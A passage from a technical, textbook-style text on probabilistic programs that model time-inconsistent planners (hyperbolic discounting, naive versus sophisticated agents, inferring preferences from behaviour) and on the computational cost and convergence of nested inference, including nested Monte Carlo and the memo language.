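where the constant k controls how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1, a reward loses half its value when it moves from now to one step away, but only a twelfth when it moves from ten steps away to eleven.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Suppose she discounts a reward d days away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), with k = 1 per day. Today the $110 is worth $3.44 to her and the $100 is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 the $110 is worth only $55 to her, so she takes the $100. Her preference changes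 when the $100 is nine days away and both are worth $10.

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor for every day of delay, so it never causes such a reversal. With a factor of 0.95, the two sums are worth about $21 and $22 a month ahead, and $100 and $104.50 on the day the first is due. Both values rise, but their ratio stays the same. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that, in continuous time, exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps the best plan the same as time passes. StampyAI's copy of *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* reports this result and adds that any other smooth discount curve produces reversals.

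The psychologist George Ainslie describes the result as a conflict between motives. Short-range motives depend on the spike in value as a reward gets close. Long-range motives depend on the much lower tails of the curves, but they have what Ainslie calls "the tactical advantage of governing first". How an agent uses that advantage depends on what she expects her later self to do.

### A program that calls its later self

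Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman add one argument, `delay`, to the two functions that call each other in the sequential softmax planner. Rearranged a little, their program is:

```
var agent = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions(state))
    factor(alpha * expUtility(state, action, delay))
    return action
  })
}

var expUtility = function(state, action, delay) {
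  var later = function() {
    var next = transition(state, action)
    var nextAction = sample(agent(next, delay + 1))
    return expUtility(next, nextAction, delay + 1)
  }
  return isFinal(state) ? 0
    : utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay) + expectation(Infer(later))
}
```

When the agent acts, the program calls `agent(state, 0)`, because anything she can have now is not delayed. While she plans, the simulated calls have larger delays. The call `agent(next, delay + 1)` predicts her action at the next step using her present values. This makes her a naive planner, who expects her later self to value the options as she does now.

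The sophisticated planner needs one change, in the line that predicts the next action:

```
      var nextAction = sample(agent(next, 0))
```

She now predicts that her later self will see the options at that step as immediate, which is how she will see them when she gets there. The next line still passes on `delay + 1` because the present self continues to discount the results of the later self's choices. The two planners therefore use different delays to predict a choice but the same delay to value its result.

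Suppose that k = 1, that α is large and that a woman walking to dinner can take a short route or a long one. The short route passes a doughnut shop after two steps and reaches a good restaurant after three. The long route avoids the shop and reaches the restaurant after four. The doughnut is worth 5.5, the meal is worth 10, and eating either one ends the walk. On the short route, the values change as follows:

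| Where she is | Doughnut | Meal by the short route | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.5/3 = 1.83 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Meal |
| One step along | 5.5/2 = 2.75 | 10/3 = 3.33 | Meal |
| Outside the shop | 5.5/1 = 5.5 | 10/2 = 5 | Doughnut |

At the start, the meal by the long route is worth 10/5 = 2. The two planners compare the routes differently:

| Planner | Predicted choice at the shop | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | What happens |
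|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Walk on, from `agent(shop, 2)` | 2.5 | 2 | Takes the short route and eats the doughnut |
| Sophisticated | Eat the doughnut, from `agent(shop, 0)` | 1.83 | 2 | Takes the long route and eats the meal |

The naive planner ends up with an outcome she valued at 1.83 at the start, the lowest of the three. An exponential discounter would never take the long route, because it leads to the same meal one step later and she has no temptation to avoid.

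The sophisticated planner takes the detour more often than not only if α is above about 2.2, which makes her choices at the shop fairly consistent. At α = 20, she takes it 97% of the time. At α = 1, she would eat the doughnut only 62% of the time, so the short route is worth 2.08 to her and she slightly prefers it.

### Procrastination and a bottle of wine

A planner who correctly predicts her own future choices may do better or worse for it, depending on whether the cost or the reward comes first. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin study a person who must do an activity exactly once. Naive people, who mispredict their future choices, put off the activity when its cost is immediate and do it too soon when its reward is immediate. Sophisticated people, who predict their choices correctly, delay less in the first case but act even sooner in the second.

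The program shows both effects. In this example, a task has utility −1 on the day the planner does it and 4.5 on the next day. The 4.5 falls by 0.1 each time she puts the task off, which she can do at most eight times, and k = 2. On the first day, she values working immediately at −1 + 4.5/3 = 0.5 and working the next day at −1/3 + 4.4/5 = 0.55. A naive planner therefore waits, intending to work the next day, but then makes the same comparison and waits again. She works only at the last opportunity, when the alternative is to get nothing.

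The sophisticated planner also waits on the first day, because she correctly predicts that she will work on the second. On the second day, she foresees that if she waits again, she won't work for another two days. Waiting is worth 0.40 to her and working now is worth 0.47, so she does the task.

For immediate rewards, suppose that she has a bottle of wine that improves with age. It is worth 4 this year, 7 next year, 13 in the third year and 24 in the fourth, when she has to drink it, and k = 1. The naive planner waits for the fourth year, since 24/4 = 6 is more than 4. In the second year she still plans to wait, but in the third year 13 is more than 24/2 = 12, and she drinks it. The sophisticated planner predicts this. Since she would drink the wine in the third year, waiting in the second year is worth only 13/2 = 6.5, less than the 7 she could have at once. So she would drink it in the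 second year, which makes waiting today worth only 7/2 = 3.5, less than 4. She drinks it now and gets 4, whereas the naive planner, who predicts her own choices wrongly, gets 13.

### What an observer can learn from a detour

To infer people's preferences from behaviour like this, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman placed the planner inside an outer inference, as in inverse planning. They used a small street map with two branches of a doughnut chain, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the program can represent food that tastes good but leaves the person feeling worse.

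In one episode, Alice walks along the shortest path to the café, then turns off and eats at the second doughnut branch. A consistent person would have gone to the first branch, which was closer to where she started, if she wanted a doughnut, or kept going if she wanted the café. A naive planner who preferred the café would do what Alice did. In the other episode, Beth reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the second branch, as a sophisticated planner would.

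The outer program draws the agent's utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her values of k and α, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. It then conditions on her observed path. For Alice, the result is that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnut.

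The observer can get a similar bound from the woman walking to dinner. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1, that the doughnut is worth 5.5 and that the woman is a sophisticated planner with a large α, but does not know the value of the meal. If she takes the long route, the meal must be worth between 9.2 and 11. If it were worth less, she would prefer to take the short route and eat the doughnut, and if it were worth more, she would trust herself to walk past the shop. This range is much more precise than what the observer could learn from seeing her go straight to the restaurant.

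Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had shown a preference for the café. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they scored four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, but the test was still easy because the earlier episodes had already shown what the agent liked and the listed explanations included temptation.

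The second experiment was harder because participants had no earlier episodes and no assurance that the agent knew which restaurants were open. In Beth's episode, the noodle shop was closed. The 31 people who saw Alice's path and the 40 who saw Beth's wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. The model and the participants agreed on the three most probable kinds of explanation, but this agreement is modest because there were only four categories. Both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Many people may have thought that Beth walked to the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model gives temptation a lower probability because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities, like the range from 9.2 to 11 above.

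In the third experiment, 50 people saw three episodes by the same agent, who ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's long path to the café once, and judged whether she preferred the doughnuts or the café. The model gave the café a probability of 59%, and 54% of the participants chose it. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that people discount the more frequent choice when they see evidence of temptation. They report a 95% margin of 7 points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%, so the result fits an even split as well as it fits the model. It does show that many people do not simply count choices.

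An observer who assumes that the agent is consistent infers her preferences roughly by counting her choices. From the same three episodes, Evans and colleagues' consistent model infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat her long walk to the café as noise. It then predicts her future choices poorly because it treats her behavior as erratic. In the simpler example, such an observer would see the naive walker eat a doughnut and conclude that she prefers doughnuts to the meal, although the meal is worth almost twice as much to her.

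The error also affects predictions. In the StampyAI copy of the textbook, an observer watches someone put off a task like the one above, day after day. With two days left, an observer who assumes consistency has nearly concluded that she doesn't care about the reward, and gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do the task at the last minute. An observer who allows for naive discounting gives a probability of about 0.2. When she does the task on the final day, the observer who assumed consistency has to conclude that her choices are extremely noisy and that she values the reward highly. The other observer raises the estimate of how much she values the reward and barely changes the estimate of the noise.

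All of these inferences treat the undiscounted utility as what the agent really prefers. One could object that the person outside the shop prefers the doughnut, and that this preference counts too. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* offers some support for calling it a mistake, with evidence that hyperbolic choices about money come from the difficulty of valuing delayed payments. Almost the same pattern appears in similar calculations that involve no delay. But if difficulty is the cause, k should change with the difficulty of the problem, and a model that gives each person a fixed k will be wrong in another way. Difficulty with arithmetic also seems unlikely to explain why a doughnut is tempting.

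Evans and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is an imperfect standard for such models and that their settings were simple. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the preferences of an agent whose errors fade as it learns to act well. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

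### Binding the later self

The program encodes Strotz's older theory of what a person should do if she knows that her plans will change. Strotz described two remedies. She can bind herself in advance, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. The sophisticated planner does the second.

In his 1997 work on saving, David Laibson treated a person's later selves as players in a game, each choosing in response to what the others will do. He used a simpler discount curve, which multiplies every future reward by β and then by δ for each step of delay. Lecture slides from Duke University (2024) define a consistent person as having β = 1, and naive and sophisticated people as having β below 1, with only the sophisticated ones knowing that it will stay below 1. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the doughnut is worth 2.23 at the start, the short route to the meal 3.65 and the long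 route 3.28. Outside the shop, the doughnut is worth 5.5 and the meal 4.5. Both planners therefore behave as they did under the hyperbolic curve.

In Laibson's (2015) later model of putting off a task, the agent would like her future selves to minimise her long-run costs, but in equilibrium they don't. This gives a sophisticated agent a reason to accept binding deadlines, and the woman walking to dinner has the same reason to commit. If she could make sure that she walked past the shop, the short route would be worth 2.5 instead of 1.83, so she would give up as much as 0.5 of present value to avoid the detour. The naive planner would give up nothing, because she already expects to walk past. An exponential discounter would have no use for commitment either, and MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the subject treats people's restricting their own choices as evidence against the exponential model.

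A third kind of planner chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it without being bound. A programmer can write her by drawing the complete plan in one `Infer`, valuing it with the delays as they stand at the start, and then carrying it out without calling `agent` again. She takes the short route, walks past the doughnut and eats the meal:

| Planner | What she eats | Steps to reach it | Value at the start |
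|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Doughnut | 2 | 1.83 |
| Sophisticated | Meal | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps to her plan | Meal | 3 | 2.5 |

Judged by the walker's preferences at the start, keeping to the plan is best. Outside the shop, though, it means choosing something worth 5 to her over something worth 5.5. An agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is in a similar position when she has resolved to leave the small prize and can see that both boxes are full. But the Newcomb agent's utilities have stayed the same and only her information has changed, whereas the walker no longer wants what she planned for. It is therefore harder to call the walker irrational if she gives in.

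### Predicted, not controlled

The sophisticated planner treats her later self like another person whose behaviour she can predict. She can choose the situation her later self will face, but not what her later self will do in it. This account rests on several assumptions.

To avoid the doughnut, she has to predict her later preferences precisely. Suppose she realises that she will be tempted but thinks her later k will be 0.8, when it will actually be 1. She then expects to value the meal at 5.56 outside the shop, slightly more than the doughnut, so she takes the short route and eats the doughnut, like the naive planner.

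The program also assumes that her resolutions have no effect. `state` does not record what she decided earlier, so `agent(shop, 0)` returns the same distribution whether or not she promised herself to walk on. If breaking that promise lowered her utility by 0.6, the doughnut would be worth only 4.9 and she would walk past the shop. The programmer can represent this by adding the promise to the state, but then has to explain where the penalty comes from.

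Finally, the program draws each prediction separately, so her choice today is no evidence about her later choices. This matters if she passes the shop regularly. Suppose she is outside it now, in 10 steps and in 20 steps, with the meal one step after each visit. If she considers only today's visit, the doughnut is worth 5.5 and the meal 5. If the program instead draws her choice once and uses it for all three visits, eating the doughnut every time is worth 5.5 + 5.5/11 + 5.5/21 = 6.26 and walking on every time is worth 10/2 + 10/12 + 10/22 = 6.29, so she walks on.

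Her preferences and her discounting are the same in both calculations. A follower of CDT would reject the second calculation unless today's choice forms a habit, because otherwise eating one doughnut does not cause her to eat the next. A follower of EDT would accept it if today's choice is good evidence about her choices on other days. If she can persuade herself that today is an exception, she is back to comparing 5.5 with 5.

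## What nested inference costs and when it converges

An agent in these programs has to run another inference to predict her own later choices or another player's. Most of the exact percentages so far come from problems small enough to list every possible run. Larger problems need either a way to reuse work or random sampling. Sampling inside an inference can shift which choices an agent favors, as well as make her answers noisier.

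### Counting the calls

In the Prisoner's Dilemma program `player(depth)`, the outer `Infer` tries cooperating and defecting, and for each action the inner `Infer` calls `player(depth - 1)` to predict the other player. Each call therefore makes two more, down to depth 0, where the opponent is modeled as choosing at random. If C(d) is the total number of calls needed to evaluate `player(d)`, including the first, then C(0) = 1 and C(d) = 1 + 2 × C(d − 1), so C(d) = 2^(d + 1) − 1.

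Most of this work is repetition. If the programmer wraps the function in WebPPL's `cache`, the program computes each depth only once.

| Depth | Calls without a cache | Calls with a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 63 | 6 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,647 | 31 |

Each call enumerates six runs, two in the outer `Infer` and two in each of the two inner ones. At depth 20, the total is about 12.6 million runs without a cache and 126 with one.

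The programmer could also avoid the repeated calls here by calling `player(depth - 1)` once, before the line that draws `mine`, since the prediction doesn't depend on the player's own move. In the teacher example with two dice, a single call can't replace the others because their arguments differ. The learner considers what a teacher would show with each die, and each of those teachers considers how a learner would respond to each of three faces, so one more level multiplies the number of calls by about six. At depth 10, one learner makes about 97 million calls without a cache and 51 with one.

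The hiker's planner repeats even more work. `expUtility` calls `agent` to predict the next move and then evaluates that move again, so with two actions, each extra step multiplies the number of calls by four, even if every move succeeds. With a cache, the program makes at most three calls for each combination of square and remaining time.

A cache helps only if the program repeats calls with the same arguments. Suppose an agent makes one of two possible observations at every step, and the program passes her whole history as an argument. After 20 steps there are more than a million possible histories, each with its own cache entry.

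### Recursions that need their own result

A cache also fails if a call depends on itself. This happens with Sally's choice at the vending machine if the programmer writes the conditioning as rejection sampling. The function draws a button and a food, returns the button if the food is a cookie, and otherwise calls itself. The recursive call needs a result that isn't in the cache yet, and a list of the possible runs never ends, because the function could draw something other than a cookie any number of times.

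The answer is still easy to find with algebra. Let x be the probability that the function returns b. On the first attempt, Sally presses b and gets a cookie with probability 0.45. With probability 0.5 she gets no cookie and the process starts again. So x = 0.45 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.9. A computer can solve the equation by starting from x = 0 and substituting repeatedly, which gives 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and so on towards 0.9.

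The dynamic programming algorithm that Stuhlmüller and Goodman published in 2012 does this for any program with discrete draws. It steps through the program and builds a graph in which each distinct function call gets one node and each random draw gets branches weighted by their probabilities. When the program repeats a call, the algorithm adds a reference to the existing node instead of running the call again. Whenever it finds a new value that a call can return, it resumes at every place that was waiting for that call, using the new value.

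The finished graph is a system of equations like the one for x. The algorithm groups the equations that depend on each other and solves the groups in order, using repeated substitution or Newton's method within each group. The earlier systems IBAL and PRISM also shared repeated work, but they could not handle programs in which infinitely many runs lead to the same result.

Random stopping produces programs of this kind. In Corpora Lab's version of the bar game, Alice simulates Bob, who simulates Alice 20% of the time, so enumeration would never finish. The problem can instead be written as two equations, one for Alice and one for Bob, and solved in three rounds of substitution. Starting from an even chance, Alice's probability of going to the first bar becomes 59.9%, then 61.0%, then 61.1%, where it stays. If Alice and Bob always simulated each other, neither call would ever return a first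 value for the other to use. The algorithm would then find no answer, which is correct because such a program never finishes.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman compared their algorithm with rejection sampling and with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one run of a program to another by small random changes. On a model of how listeners interpret "some", their algorithm's running time grew linearly with the depth of reasoning, while that of both sampling methods grew exponentially. They also ran a stochastic version of the blue-eyed islanders puzzle with four islanders. All islanders with the same eye colour do the same computation on a given day, so the algorithm does it once for each colour. It gave the expected result, a high probability that everyone leaves on the fourth day. Neither sampling method was practical on this problem.

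These problems are small, and the algorithm was still not fast in absolute terms. It took about six seconds to return the exact answer for a model of a tug-of-war with only 12 binary random draws. It cannot handle programs with continuous quantities.

### Sampling inside sampling

When a program has too many runs to list and too little repetition to exploit, the remaining option is to sample. An ordinary Monte Carlo estimate averages a quantity over random draws. Nested Monte Carlo does this at two levels. The outer level draws N values of some variable y, and for each one the inner level draws M further samples and averages them. The estimate is

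(1/N) × Σ f(yₙ, average over M samples of φ(yₙ, z)), summing over the N outer draws.

In a softmax planner, y is the action, φ is the utility of one simulated outcome, and f is the exponential that turns an estimated utility into a weight. The planner draws T = N × M inner samples in total.

If f were a straight line, the errors in the inner averages would cancel out over many outer draws, and M = 1 would be enough. But when f is curved, as the exponential is, the errors don't cancel, and the estimate converges to a wrong number as N grows unless M grows too.

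*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth et al., 2017) derives how fast the error shrinks. If f is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, the mean squared error is of order 1/N + 1/M. If f also has a continuous derivative, the error is of order 1/N + 1/M². The 1/N term comes from the randomness of the outer draws. The 1/M² term is the square of the bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

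In the smooth case, the cheapest way to shrink both terms together is to make N proportional to M². Then M is proportional to T^(1/3) and N to T^(2/3), and the mean squared error falls as 1/T^(2/3), compared with 1/T without nesting. With D levels of nesting the best rate is 1/T^(2/(D+2)), and a programmer who increases the samples equally at every level gets only 1/T^(1/(D+1)). The formulas become easier to compare as the increase in samples needed to make the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) ten times smaller:

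| Levels of nesting | Mean squared error, best allocation | Extra samples, best allocation | Extra samples, equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/T | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 1/T^(2/3) | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 1/T^(1/2) | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 3 | 1/T^(2/5) | 100,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

So each additional mind that an agent simulates by sampling multiplies the computation needed for one more decimal place by ten, even with the best allocation of samples. These rates hold for large T, and their constants depend on the problem, especially on how strongly f curves and how much the inner samples vary.

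*Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) discusses two ways to reduce the computation. The first chooses the number of inner samples separately for each outer draw. Under its assumptions, reducing the error tenfold takes about 316 times as many samples instead of 1,000. The second, multilevel Monte Carlo, starts with many outer draws that use few inner samples each, then adds corrections for the difference that more inner samples would make. The corrections vary less than the estimates, so they need fewer outer draws.

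### What too few samples do to a planner

The earlier choice between a sure 5 and a 10% chance of 10 showed that a planner takes risks if each outer run estimates expected utility from a few fresh samples. At α = 1, with M samples per outer run, the gamble's weight approaches (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10/M))^M as the number of outer runs grows, while the sure 5 has weight exp(5). The table's middle column gives the resulting choices. The papers on nested Monte Carlo don't use this example, and its figures come from summing over the possible samples.

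| Inner samples | Takes the gamble, with a fresh estimate in every outer run | Takes the gamble, with one estimate for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| No limit | 1.8% | 1.8% |

With one inner sample, the planner is exactly the outcome-weighted agent. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* proves more generally that estimates with a fixed number M of inner samples are too high on average when f is strictly convex, as the exponential is. Every sample of the sure thing is 5, so its estimate is exact and only the gamble benefits from this bias.

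The size of the effect depends on the ratio of α to M. The planner scores an action by

(M/α) × log of the mean of exp(α × U / M),

which is the outcome-weighted score with α/M in place of α. To raise α without making the agent more risk-seeking, a programmer therefore has to raise M by the same factor. At α = 5, an exact softmax planner takes the gamble about twice in a billion choices. With ten inner samples she takes it 93% of the time, and she needs at least 12 to prefer the sure thing.

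The last column comes from a different program, which enumerates the two actions, estimates each action's utility once, and chooses by the softmax rule. With a single sample, the gamble looks like a certain 10 one time in ten, and the agent then nearly always takes it. But the program doesn't repeat the estimate and favour the lucky repeats, so the agent is wrong about as often as the sample is misleading. Because there are only two actions, the program can also keep adding samples to the same two averages instead of starting again, which is the sampling version of a cache. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* shows that the ordinary 1/N rate returns when the outer variable has finitely many possible values.

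### The missing normalising constant

MCMC seems to avoid these problems because it never needs the total weight of a program's runs. The standard method, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes a change to the current run and accepts or rejects it by comparing the weights of the two runs. Normalizing would divide both weights by the same total, so the total cancels.

In a nested program, the inner inference's normalizing total doesn't cancel. Suppose a chain inferring the widget tester's threshold proposes a move from 0.4 to 0.5. The prior makes 0.5 twice as likely. Each of the three observed widgets is also more probable under the stricter tester, because the inner `Infer` divides by the share of widgets that pass, which is 0.65 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.35 at 0.5. The correct ratio is 2 × (0.65/0.35)³, or about 12.8. A chain that left out the shares would use a ratio of 2 and converge to the flat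 program's answer.

With seven kinds of widget, a computer can calculate the shares exactly. In most larger programs it has to estimate them by sampling, so the weight of a run depends on the reciprocal of an estimate. The reciprocal is nonlinear, so this is nested Monte Carlo again. Rainforth (2018) proves in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* that the mean squared error here is of order 1/N + 1/M², and that this is the exact rate, not just an upper bound.

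He also checked whether an existing language got the answer right. His test program in Anglican, a probabilistic language similar to Church, drew one number in an outer query and passed it to an inner query, which drew a second number and conditioned on some data. His reference answer used five million outer samples with a thousand inner samples each. Anglican's results clearly differed from the reference and were close to the results of ignoring the inner condition, because Anglican by default did the equivalent of drawing two inner samples, however long the outer query ran. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), a tutorial, likewise compares the way existing languages handle nested models to naive nested Monte Carlo.

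Suppose Sally's inner query draws M buttons from the action prior, weights each by its chance of giving a cookie, and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. With M = 1, the weight has no effect and she presses b half the time. With M = 2, half of the pairs contain both buttons, and the query picks b from these 90% of the time. The other pairs contain the same button twice, and half of them are b, so she presses b 70% of the time overall. With M = 10, she presses b 88% of the time, and this approaches 90% as M grows.

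In this example, taking too few samples pulls Sally towards her habits, whereas in the lottery it made the agent take risks. An observer who uses a two-sample model of Sally also learns too little from what she does. If he sees her press b on the machine whose b button is broken, he puts the probability that she wants a cookie at 61%, when the correct value is 70%.

Running a Markov chain for the inner query doesn't avoid the problem, because every value that the outer query passes in defines a different inner inference. The program has to start a new chain for each value, and the chains have to get longer as the outer query continues. Rainforth expected this to converge but left the proof to later work.

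Rainforth's own remedy is an online version of nested Monte Carlo that uses more inner samples for later inner calls and leaves earlier samples unchanged. In the ordinary method, getting a more accurate answer means improving every earlier inner estimate, which is awkward in a language that has already returned those samples to the user. He recommends setting the number of inner samples to the square root of the number of outer samples so far, with a minimum to keep the earliest estimates from being very poor. For one level of nesting and the same total budget, the online version's variance is eventually about 24% lower than the ordinary method's, and its bias is at most 1.75 times as large. On his test program, its results were indistinguishable from the reference.

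A nested program needs none of this if its outer query uses only the total weight of the inner query. An unbiased estimate of that total is then enough, even from a fixed number of samples. Rainforth calls this nested conditioning. Outcome weighting is an example, because the total weight of the simulated outcomes is the mean of exp(α × U), and a single outcome gives an unbiased estimate of it. Outcome weighting therefore converges at the ordinary rate with one inner sample, to the risk-seeking choices that its formula defines. Its lower computational demand may explain some of its appeal, since the softmax planner passes an estimated expectation through an exponential and so converges at the slower nested rates.

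### What a nested program means

An inference method can only be right or wrong relative to an agreed meaning for the program. The widget tester's meaning is clear because the inner `Infer` returns a normalised distribution for each threshold. It would be less clear if the observer's prior also included a threshold of 0.8, because no widget passes that tester and there is nothing to normalise. Rainforth's results assume that this never occurs. Recursion can also make a program's meaning unclear, since a program like the bar game never returns anything without a depth bound.

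*Lilac* (2023), a logic for proving facts about conditional probability, cites Zhang and Amin's 2022 paper on "semantics and contextual equivalence" for programs with nested queries and recursion. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if no surrounding program could reveal a difference between them. A programmer who rewrites code to make it faster needs the new version to be equivalent to the old one in this sense. Moving the call to `player(depth - 1)` above the draw of `mine` preserves equivalence, but removing the inner `Infer` from the widget tester does not, because an observer who sees three widgets then gets a different answer.

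### Languages for reasoning about reasoning

The main recent tool is memo, the language whose compiler stops one agent's choice from depending directly on what only another agent knows. The project began in June 2024, when researchers at a conference complained to each other that models of agents reasoning about other agents took weeks to write and sometimes days to run, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the language.

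memo uses enumeration, but it doesn't list runs one after another. It turns each inference into operations on arrays and passes them to JAX, a Google library that compiles array programs to run on ordinary processors or on graphics processors. For the two-action recursion, the array for each depth has two entries, which the program computes from the array for the depth below. A planner on a grid of 25 squares with four moves needs an array of 2,500 entries for each step, one for every combination of square, move and next square. A graphics processor can work on many entries simultaneously because none of them depends on the others.

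The developers' README for *memo* reports speedups of 3,000 times or more and programs a third as long as before. According to PyPI's *memo lang* page, a solver for planning problems in which the agent can't see the full state takes 15 lines in memo and runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. These are the developers' own figures, and MIT's article says that the speedup reaches 3,000 times "in some cases". Researchers also save time on writing and debugging. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of memo's designers, says some models that would have taken a year to develop and test might now take a week. Even with these savings, the number of combinations grows just as fast with each additional variable.

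The arrays are also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in a parameter would affect the model's predictions. Someone fitting α to people's choices can therefore follow the slope to the best value instead of trying many values in turn. MIT reports that researchers at nine universities use memo, and Chandra and colleagues' 2026 paper on theories of mind cites ten papers from 2025 and 2026 as examples of work that relied on memo.

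Since memo enumerates, it has no inner samples and none of the biases described above, but every variable must have finitely many values. The README recommends WebPPL or Gen, another probabilistic language, for unlimited sets of hypotheses, and Gen for modeling inference methods themselves, such as MCMC. Programmers can often truncate an infinite set with little error. Sally's prior on the number of button presses has no upper limit, but stopping at ten presses leaves out only about 0.0006% of the probability. Continuous quantities need a grid, which can take a lot of memory and computation. If a model considers five quantities together, with 100 grid points each, the array has ten billion entries.
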